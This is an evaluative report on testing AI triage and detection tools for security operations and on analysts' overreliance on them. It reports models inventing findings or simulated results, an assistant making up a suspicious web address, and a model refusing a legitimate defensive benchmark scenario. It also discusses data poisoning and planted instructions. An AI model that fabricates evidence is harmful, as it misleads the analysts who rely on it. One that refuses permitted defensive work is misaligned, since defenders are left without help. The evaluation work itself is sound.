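The tool may invent findings. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study by Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, tested eleven models on 229 questions that required them to analyse files from 25 training incidents. Some models made up answers or described simulated results instead of analysing the files. Invention was among the three main causes of failure for two of the Llama models and OpenAI's o3-mini, but not for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two still gave confident wrong answers to 15% and 11% of the questions respectively.

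An assistant may also simply repeat the alert. If it responds to a "suspicious foreign login" alert by reporting a suspicious foreign login, its report looks like an investigation but contains no new evidence. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 794 cases from 129 incident patterns, therefore credits an agent only for concrete evidence that goes beyond the alert.

Other failures come from evidence that the assistant never finds. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs and ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were caused by an attack. The model received one alert at a time and had to search the logs before closing or escalating it. Across five common ways of organising its work, the model wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

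The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. In the simplest setup, it closed 80% of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 28% when at least one search found something. A search can find nothing because it covered the wrong machine or the wrong hour. In four of the five setups, the model also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though people might never look at a closed alert again.

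Telling the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one setup the model corrected 16 wrong verdicts and reversed 79 correct ones, and in another it corrected 25 and reversed 132. The simplest setup used the least computing power and scored best overall.

The 225 alerts came from a single attack scenario, so closing 40% of them does not mean missing 40% of attacks. An analyst who received the other 134 would very likely have found the intruder. The test also used GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

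The same input can also produce different answers. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an agent that ran ten identical scans for flaws in Pillow, a software library for handling images. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Of the 243 different findings reported overall, only 56 appeared in all ten scans. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise found that no model gave consistent results over three runs.

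In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran models five times on the same code. Of the flaws the models reported that Snyk's own scanner had also found, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the models' additional findings. Snyk sells the scanner it used as the reference, and some of the additional findings may be real, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who plans to rely on a single run.

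These studies concern code, but an agency has the same problem with alerts if an assistant closes a case today that it would escalate tomorrow. Repeating each investigation can reveal which verdicts are unstable, but it does not necessarily make them right. When Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 investigate each alert three times and took the majority verdict, it still closed 54% of the attack alerts.

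### Results on benchmarks of security work

CyberSOCEval, which Meta and CrowdStrike released in September 2025, mainly tests reading and reasoning. It has 609 multiple-choice questions about logs from malicious programs and 588 questions about 45 reports on attackers and their methods. To get credit for a question, a model must select every correct option and no others. Models scored 23–34% on the malware questions, where random guessing would score less than 1%, and 43–53% on the report questions, where it would score about 2%. A model that picks four of five correct options gets no credit, so a score of 30% does not mean that 70% of the model's statements are false.

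The benchmark itself contained an error. Cyber Security News' *Open Source CyberSOCEval Sets New Standards for AI in Malware Analysis* reported the original malware scores as roughly 15–28%. A Microsoft team then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results. An agency that had rejected a model because of the original scores would have relied on a faulty test.

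The incidents that Jajodia and colleagues used are closer to an analyst's work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. One reason for the gap is that an early mistake leads to later ones. A model that fails to extract a malicious file from the network traffic cannot explain what the file does.

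The same researchers also tested alert triage. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 attacks and flagged none of 80 harmless alerts, far better than GPT-4.1 did in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. The newer model probably explains part of the difference. The task was also easier, because the researchers supplied the relevant network traffic with each alert instead of making the model find it. With only 80 harmless alerts tested, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 4%. At that rate, GPT-5 would flag about 370 of the Office's 10,000 daily false alerts as attacks.

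Tsegai and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4.1 by reorganising the work. In their system, AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, challenges it. A third makes the final decision or sends the case back for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or has done a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and 95% of its escalations were real. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

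If the Office put AIDA behind its detector and got the same error rates as in the test, AIDA would escalate 96 of the 99 real alerts and about 117 of the 10,000 false ones each day. Analysts would receive about 213 alerts, which they have time to review. Of these, 45% would be real, up from 1% without AIDA but less than half the 95% in the test. The base rate explains the gap between the test and the Office, since attacks caused 18% of the alerts in the test and only 1% at the Office.

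There is also reason to doubt that AIDA would do as well there. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the test and no harmless alerts. An instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA on both precision and missed attacks, though its author would have needed to know in advance which rules to pick. AIDA also missed one of the two alerts about privilege escalation, where an intruder gains greater powers over a system. Two alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but an analyst would especially want to catch this stage of an attack. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

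The choice of model made a large difference. With the same AIDA design, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 on a sample of 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks. If a supplier replaces the model inside a product, the agency should treat the product as a new tool.

None of these triage tests covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, which do much better on some related tasks. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests whether agents can clean up malware and work out what a program does without its source code. In one set of results, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt 83–91% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 44–64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers added one sentence to the task explaining how they would grade malware cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 76% to 82%.

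A capable model may also refuse the work because defenders' files contain the kind of malicious code its safety rules cover. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for responding to intrusions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of the ten scenarios on every attempt. The model's published average leaves out that scenario. An agency should count a refusal as a failure, since someone still has to respond to the alert.

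### CISA's pilot and what has changed since

Laboratory benchmarks cannot show how much a tool adds to what an agency already has. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* summarises an early government test of this. From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA compared products that use AI to find software flaws with products that do not. The AI products, some of which use language models, all had to be available by the end of 2023. The team tested them during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment.

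The two settings complement each other. In a controlled environment, testers can plant known flaws and count how many a tool misses. On a working network, they can see how well the tool works with old software, unusual configurations and staff who have other work to do.

CISA found that AI tools were best used to supplement existing tools, not replace them. Some took analysts substantial time to learn but brought negligible improvement, and some were unpredictable in ways that were difficult to troubleshoot. The warning is sensible, but CISA's fact sheet gives no accuracy figures for other agencies to use.

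The tools have improved greatly since the pilot, which took place before models such as Mythos appeared. Agencies that must keep their code on their own computers also have better options. Anyone, including an attacker, can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

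Agencies also have less time to fix flaws. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that attackers first use a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. It also reports that many security teams are exploring agents to find and repair flaws, though Mandiant sells services in this field.

As AI produces more reports of flaws, more reports need checking. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says CISA's Gold Eagle programme now receives AI-enabled reports in bulk, validates them and removes duplicates. CISA's advice to supplement existing tools may therefore need to be reconsidered, but its concern about unpredictability still applies to some models, as the ten scans of Pillow show. An agency could repeat the 2024 comparison with current models and publish the counts this time.

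### Attackers who try to cause mistakes

A detector's catch rate describes only the attacks used in the test, and real attackers adapt. If a detector catches 99% of test attacks, an attacker who can buy or study it will look for the 1% it misses. Agencies therefore need separate tests of how well the detector handles deliberate attempts to deceive it.

An attacker may try to corrupt the data a tool learns from. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker could teach an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The risk is greatest where a tool keeps learning after deployment. For example, CISA's tool for finding personal information in shared threat data learns from reviewers' feedback. An agency using any such tool needs to know who can supply feedback and whether the tool still performs well on a protected set of cases it has never learned from.

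Attackers also disguise their activity. Jajodia and colleagues' test included 39 questions about techniques for avoiding detection, such as hiding code in unusual formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each answered 74% correctly, up from 51–54% for two older models. On questions about reconnaissance, such as scans for open ports, the two newer models scored 100% and 90%. All these questions were about incidents that someone had identified, so a detector watching live traffic might do worse.

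Agencies also need to know how often planted instructions mislead a language-model assistant, but few measurements have been published for security-operations tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, examined four benchmarks and found that none directly measures how well analysts' tools resist such instructions. The benchmarks also do not measure triage accuracy on real alerts or the rate of invented findings.

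The Office would have to run its own test. Its security team could add harmless test instructions to copies of old cases and count how many verdicts change. Even if none changed in 100 attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 3%. That rate might be tolerable for accidental errors, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have nearly an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

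### The test record to ask for

M-25-21 requires testing before deployment only for high-impact uses, but an official can ask for a written test record before authorising any tool. A useful record contains:

- the date and the exact configuration, including the model, its instructions, the alert threshold and the logs it can read, with a rule that any significant change requires a new test;
- the source and period of the test events, which should be later than the training data, along with who labelled them and how often two reviewers disagreed;
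- the numbers of attacks caught, attacks missed and false alerts for each type of attack, since "20 out of 20" is more informative than "100%";
- the expected alerts and precision at the agency's own volume for several base rates, because nobody knows the true one (for the Office's detector, 10, 100 and 1,000 malicious events a day would give precision of about 0.1%, 1% and 9%);
- the results of the agency's existing rules on the same events;
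- for a language-model assistant, how many verdicts changed over repeated runs, how many of its stated facts a reviewer could find in the logs, and how many cases ended in a refusal or a crash;
- the results of the deception tests and the number of attempts;
- the results that would lead the official to reject or withdraw the tool, which the official should write down before the test begins.

The Office should also run the tool beside its current process for a few weeks without letting it close anything. To measure how many attacks a detector misses, the Office should stage realistic ones and count how many the detector catches. Randomly sampling the events it ignored would reveal little, because even if the detector missed every attack, a sample of 1,000 events would have only about a 1% chance of containing a malicious one. Sampling does work for a triage assistant. If the assistant would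 have closed 40% of the 99 real alerts each day, a random sample of 1,000 alerts that it marked for closure would contain about four attacks, enough to reveal a serious problem before anyone relies on the assistant.

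## How far analysts and officials over-rely on AI

A tool's test record shows how often it is wrong when it works alone. The harm from its mistakes also depends on its users, because an analyst can catch a wrong verdict, accept it or never see it. Researchers have measured how people handle AI mistakes mainly among students, online workers and doctors. Most trials with security analysts come from companies that sell the tools.

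### Overreliance and justified trust

Analysts make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by locking a payroll officer's account because an AI assistant mistook her holiday login for a thief's. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the tool raised no alert, for example by never checking a thief's login from a local address. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people made both kinds of error with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work. An analyst who accepts a tool's wrong judgment that an alert is harmless makes both errors at once, by following bad advice and failing to act.

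Agreeing with a tool is not overreliance in itself, so an agency cannot judge whether its analysts trust a tool too much until it knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the Licensing Office's assistant closes 9,900 alerts a day and three of them are real attacks, roughly what AIDA would achieve if its test results held at the Office. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would have to spend about 550 hours rechecking 3,300 closed alerts to find one mistake, so accepting most of the closures is reasonable. If 40 of the closed alerts were real attacks instead, finding one would take about 40 hours, which may well be worthwhile.

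*From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person agrees with, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. An agency needs to measure both, because analysts who reject every AI answer would score zero on overreliance. It also needs a comparison group that works without the AI, since some people who agree with a wrong answer would have made the same mistake on their own.

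### Cadets and the public

The closest evidence on government personnel comes from a military experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

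Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These rates look low partly because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, when AI was less familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot prove it. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, which matter more when a tool decides which alerts people see.

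The 702 members of the public came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The newer paper used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets. In the full sample, people changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. Background in AI did not predict automation bias in the newer comparison, so it is unclear whether general knowledge of AI would protect an analyst from it.

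### When correcting the AI takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants in the United States. Participants were asked to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted mistakes. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

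Participants who had to supply the right figure corrected fewer mistakes, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The effect was small, but it matters for security work because missing a mistake and changing a correct answer rarely do equal harm. At the Office, an analyst might close an alert with one click but have to write a report to escalate it. If analysts responded as these participants did, they would accept more wrong "harmless" verdicts, and a stable accuracy score could hide the increase.

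People with a favourable view of AI also missed more of its mistakes. Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week earlier in a survey of 1,230 of the participants. They did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people could explain the difference. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was so small.

The type of mistake mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could not recognise without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. An AI assistant makes the first kind of mistake when it gets an address in a log wrong. If it is wrong about what a payroll account may normally do, that is the second kind, and a new analyst may be unable to spot it.

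### Whether experts do better

Online workers have little at stake, so these results may exaggerate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tried to explain why nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used online workers or gave experts tasks unlike their real jobs. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also used experts and realistic tasks.

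This is encouraging for agencies with experienced analysts, but the review covers few studies and did not pool their results. Its breakdown of the nine studies also adds up to ten, not nine. None of its examples of experts' work involves network defence.

Experts can drop a correct judgment because an AI disagrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from images whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and used good advice to correct a mistake 29 times. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, though the researchers had too little data for a firm statistical test of this.

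### When people ignore a tool

Analysts can also trust a tool too little, especially after many false alarms. Only about one in a hundred alerts from the detector the Office is considering is real, so an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 99% of the time. Each of the fifteen analysts can review 48 alerts a day, and so would see a real attack about once every two days.

Security staff call the exhaustion that comes from handling alerts "alert fatigue". For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations. One manager said a language model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious. Earlier research cited in the paper links false alarms to burnout and a greater risk of missing real threats, although one study found that staff did not consider false alarms a primary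 problem.

Rejecting a correct output can have severe consequences. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In their experiment, cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when someone changed their answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

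It is less clear how quickly false alarms destroy trust. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. But in their own experiment, participants treated the next seven suggestions much the same whether the first three were wrong or correct. A few mistakes in one short session may affect trust very differently from months of false alarms at work.

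Several people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to a person. This helps only if people still read the alerts. If the Office made its assistant more cautious and escalations doubled, the assistant could flag more attacks while analysts gave each alert less attention.

### A trial of wrong verdicts on security analysts

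Microsoft has tested how much analysts rely on its own Phishing Triage Agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts from outside the company judge whether emails were malicious. Microsoft employees had reported all the emails as suspicious. One group worked without AI, and another saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email. A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that AI was involved.

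The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one malicious email that the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email that it appeared to flag. The table shows how often analysts gave the right answer.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
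|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of those without AI, so the wrong verdict raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points. Bono had told the analysts that about one in twenty "not malicious" verdicts was wrong. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for, may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

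Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without question, because seeing a wrong one made no statistically significant difference to their error rate. However, each analyst saw only one email wrongly labelled malicious, so the trial could have missed an increase in errors of up to about 25 percentage points.

Whether the analysts were wrong to defer to the agent depends on how much harm a missed attack does. In an average queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts wrongly flagged four fewer of the 19 harmless emails it had cleared, but missed 0.29 more malicious ones. That is about 14 false alarms avoided for each extra attack missed. At ten minutes per false alarm, the Office would save little more than two hours per missed attack, too little to justify the miss if the attack exposes the payroll. But one in twenty of the emails that the agent cleared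 in the trial was malicious. If only one in a thousand were, analysts would avoid about 720 false alarms and save 120 hours for each extra miss.

In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that, as in the actual product, analysts never see the emails it clears. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure fell to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails.

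Bono argues that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. But analysts without AI caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared, so analysts could catch many of its mistakes if its verdict did not influence them. Hiding the emails turns those mistakes into errors of omission that no analyst can catch, and many attacks could be missed this way. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue.

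### Speed and accuracy in other studies of analysts

Microsoft's earlier trials used a general security assistant. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, describes tests of it on four tasks (summarising an incident, analysing a script, writing a report and choosing a response) and reports large gains in speed and accuracy. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* puts the gains in trials with security professionals at 22% for speed and 7% for accuracy.

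*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examined live operations. Three months after organisations adopted a generative AI assistant, their average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower relative to a comparison group. The researchers warn that other differences between the groups could explain the result.

Analysts could be over-relying on AI despite average gains like these. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and analysts alone are right 85%, accuracy rises even if analysts accept all of the assistant's mistakes. Resolution times would also fall if analysts closed incidents without checking them.

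Older automation shows a similar trade-off. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, 2022) reports a study in which 24 participants used six commercial products that gather information and automate routine steps in an investigation. Participants worked more efficiently with the products, but their written records may have become less accurate or complete. They also tended to do slightly worse with the products they preferred, so an agency should not take its analysts' enthusiasm as proof that a tool helps.

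Explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 students, using simulated alerts. Accuracy was 71% with a short written rationale and 82% when participants saw a confidence score and could choose to open the rationale. Novices tended to trust the written rationale too much. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and each person judged only four alerts per type of explanation. The study also does not report results separately for cases in which the AI was wrong. *From Text to Trust* does measure overreliance. One of its experiments tested two ways of adding a language model's analysis, and neither changed overreliance significantly.

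Evidence from everyday use is more reassuring. Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Thurner and colleagues, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one operations centre asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical data and commands, and seldom used the model for high-stakes decisions. But an analyst who asks what a command does may still accept a wrong answer, and researchers cannot detect that by counting questions.

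Practitioners expressed more concern in interviews. They gave overreliance the highest risk rating in almost every interview that Thurner and colleagues held, mainly because it could lead them to miss attacks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager predicted that people would skip a review because it was easier, "and then they skip it again and again". The researchers had included overreliance in a list of risks to rate, which may have made it more prominent, but participants may also have understated their own lapses.

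### How far this applies to government security teams

No published study appears to have measured overreliance inside a government cyber unit. The West Point study tested future officers on a task unrelated to cyber defence, while Bono tested security analysts in a private company's trial. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment closer to a cyber unit's work. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and researchers would vary the model's explanations. An agency could run this with its own staff and old cases.

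Expertise probably makes government analysts less prone to overreliance than online workers, but not immune. Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, and they still over-relied on the AI. Suppose an assistant at the Office marked 40 real attacks as harmless and analysts checked all of them. At the rates in Bono's trial, analysts would miss about 18 of the attacks if they saw the assistant's verdicts and about seven if they did not. Emails differ from login records, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

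Time pressure is likely to make overreliance worse. Microsoft's phishing trial paid participants partly for speed, but they did not have hundreds of other alerts waiting. At the Office, every extra ten minutes an analyst spends checking a verdict leaves another alert unread. It is therefore sensible for analysts to accept some verdicts unchecked, but they are over-relying on the AI if they do not reserve their checks for the alerts where a mistake would do the most harm.

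The effect of accountability is harder to predict. Participants in these experiments could not lose a job or face an inquiry over a mistake, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Analysts who expect to answer for a missed attack may check more carefully or escalate everything, but they may also follow the tool because its verdict gives them a defence. Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action. An official might therefore find it safer to accept a "harmless" verdict than to lock a claimant's account against the tool's advice.

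Officials who approve actions may be more exposed than analysts, because they often see only a summary. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a language model took less effort and were easier to read. Suppose the Office's head of payments approves a lock after reading an automatic summary that omits the claimant's recent change of address. However senior or conscientious, the official would discover the omission only by opening the underlying records or asking someone who had.

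## Arranging human review that catches mistakes

A reviewer who has no time to open the records behind an AI's verdict can do little except agree with it. The detector the Licensing Office is considering would raise 10,099 alerts a day, of which 99, or about 1%, would be real. Suppose ten of the Office's fifteen analysts review alerts and the other five investigate escalated cases. Working eight hours each, the ten would have about 29 seconds per alert, but a proper review takes ten minutes. At that pace, they would review 480 alerts a day, including only about five of the real ones.

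### What AI triage gains and what it hides

Suppose the Office adds an AI triage step that closes 95% of false alerts but also closes 5% of real ones. About 594 alerts remain, 94 of them real, and the analysts have about eight minutes for each. They can now look at nearly every real alert with some care.

But the AI also closes about five alerts a day that point to real attacks, and nobody sees them. Before, the attacks that analysts missed sat in a backlog that managers knew about. Now they are marked "closed", so the queue looks clear and the Office may believe it has dealt with everything.

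The wrongly closed alerts may also have something in common. AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, missed only seven of 225 attack alerts, but those included all three alerts about service scanning, in which an intruder looks for programs that accept connections. Three alerts are too few to establish a consistent weakness, but an attacker could exploit one repeatedly.

Analysts will miss some of the remaining attacks too. In Bono's phishing trial, professionals missed 12% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged. At that rate, the Office's analysts would miss about eleven of the 94 real alerts in their queue, more than twice the number of real alerts that the AI closes. Improving the eight-minute review could therefore prevent more misses than improving the triage.

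A more cautious triage step would miss fewer real alerts but leave less time to review each one. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a commercial triage system that, according to its developers, removed 82% of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1% of malicious ones. At those rates, the Office would miss at most one real alert every ten days, but about 1,900 alerts a day would remain, leaving two and a half minutes for each.

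### Choosing what people review

The Office can decide which alerts people read in several ways. The table assumes the same ten analysts and the invented triage step.

| What people review | Alerts a day | Time for each | Real alerts closed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,099 | 29 seconds | None |
| Alerts the AI leaves open | 594 | 8 minutes | 5 a day |
| Those, plus 95 closed alerts about critical accounts | 689 | 7 minutes | 5 a day, less any about critical accounts |
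| Those the AI leaves open, plus 100 random closed alerts | 694 | 7 minutes | 5 a day, less about one every 19 days |

Reviewing every alert fails when analysts have too little time, because they click through alerts without investigating them. If a system acts automatically on unreviewed alerts, more review can also cause it to miss more attacks, because analysts sometimes dismiss real alerts. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) simulated such a system in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, assuming that analysts confirm 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. When analysts reviewed every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

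That result follows from the simulation's assumptions. Its reviewers can only cancel an action, so every mistake they make about a real attack lowers detection. At the Office, nobody acts on an unread alert, so reading more alerts catches more attacks. Officials should therefore ask what happens to unreviewed alerts before deciding how much review is enough.

When analysts review only alerts above a threshold, as at the Office, where they read what the AI leaves open, they do not see attacks that the tool has confidently but wrongly dismissed. *REFINE* (2026), a design for AI triage, tries to prevent this by requiring first that the tool miss no threats, and only then maximising accuracy, because a missed attack continues undetected while a false alert left open only stays in the queue. This priority is sensible, but a tool that misses no threats in testing may still miss some in use. An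 agency should also avoid setting the threshold by the number of analysts on duty, since a staff cut would then lead to more missed attacks without anyone having accepted that risk.

Under review by consequence, a person reads any alert where a mistake would be especially damaging, whatever the AI's verdict. The Office might do this for its payroll and administrator accounts. If these accounted for 1% of closed alerts, analysts would have 95 more to read each day. If they accounted for 10%, the extra reading would take about 127 hours a day at eight minutes per alert, which is more than the ten analysts' combined working hours. The list of critical accounts must therefore be short. This approach fails when the list is out of date, or when an intruder starts with an unimportant account and then moves to an important one.

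A random sample of closed alerts is mainly useful for monitoring the tool. About one in 1,900 closed alerts is real, so a daily sample of 100 would contain a real one about every 19 days. If the tool got worse and began closing 40% of real alerts, the sample would contain one every two or three days, and the Office would probably notice within a few weeks. Sampling does not protect against a rare but disastrous mistake, because the sample will almost certainly miss it.

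The Office could combine these approaches by reading the 594 open alerts, the 95 about critical accounts and the random 100. Analysts would have about six minutes for each alert. The triage step must keep the alerts it closes so that they can be sampled. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts a rule produces, from narrowing the rule, which is permanent. If the rule had an exception for the nightly payroll backup, for example, an attack hidden by that exception would produce no alert and so could not appear in the sample of closed alerts.

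### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several changes to how people review AI output might help them catch more mistakes, but most of the evidence comes from fields other than cyber operations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how different displays of an AI's confidence affect analysts' decisions to escalate alerts.

Reviewers may make fewer mistakes if they decide before seeing the AI's answer. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI, which they saw either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong support distorted their judgments, especially when it came first. In Bono's trial, seeing a wrong all-clear raised analysts' miss rate by 29 percentage points. This suggests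 that the Office could remove at most that increase by hiding the AI's verdict until analysts have decided.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because people can change their minds once they see the verdict. The medical experts who assessed tumour images made their own estimates first, yet wrong advice still led them to abandon some correct ones. The method also failed in a study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three measures meant to force independent thought did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

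Such measures also take time, and people often considered the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to earlier research cited in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). If recording a first judgment took 30 seconds, doing so for all 594 open alerts would take the Office about five hours a day. Doing so for only the 100 sampled alerts would take 50 minutes. An independent judgment matters most for those alerts because the AI has already classified all of them as harmless.

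**Explanations that are easy to verify.** *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them was easier than redoing the task.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how this worked with an AI assistant in a university's security operations centre. Two researchers worked there as analysts for fourteen months and built an assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports. At first the assistant described each security service's results in words, and analysts would not rely on these descriptions. The researchers then made the software take a screenshot of each service's page, which the language model could not invent. Analysts had used the assistant on only three of the study's tickets (records of alerts) in the first four weeks. In the last four weeks for which usage is reported, they used it on 48% of all tickets.

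The three most frequent users thought that the assistant saved them roughly 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket, but the researchers had no measurements of how long tickets took without it. The study shows that analysts adopted the tool but does not show that they caught more of its mistakes. A screenshot can prove that the assistant ran a lookup but not that it searched the right machine. In one case the assistant made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

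**Planted test cases.** People overlook more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people detected fewer targets, answered "nothing there" faster and looked at fewer objects when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. AI triage may reduce this problem at the Office by raising the share of real alerts in the queue from 1% to 16%. But the share can be much lower in practice. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites measurements from an operations centre where only 0.01% of the 24,000 to 134,000 daily alerts corresponded to true attacks.

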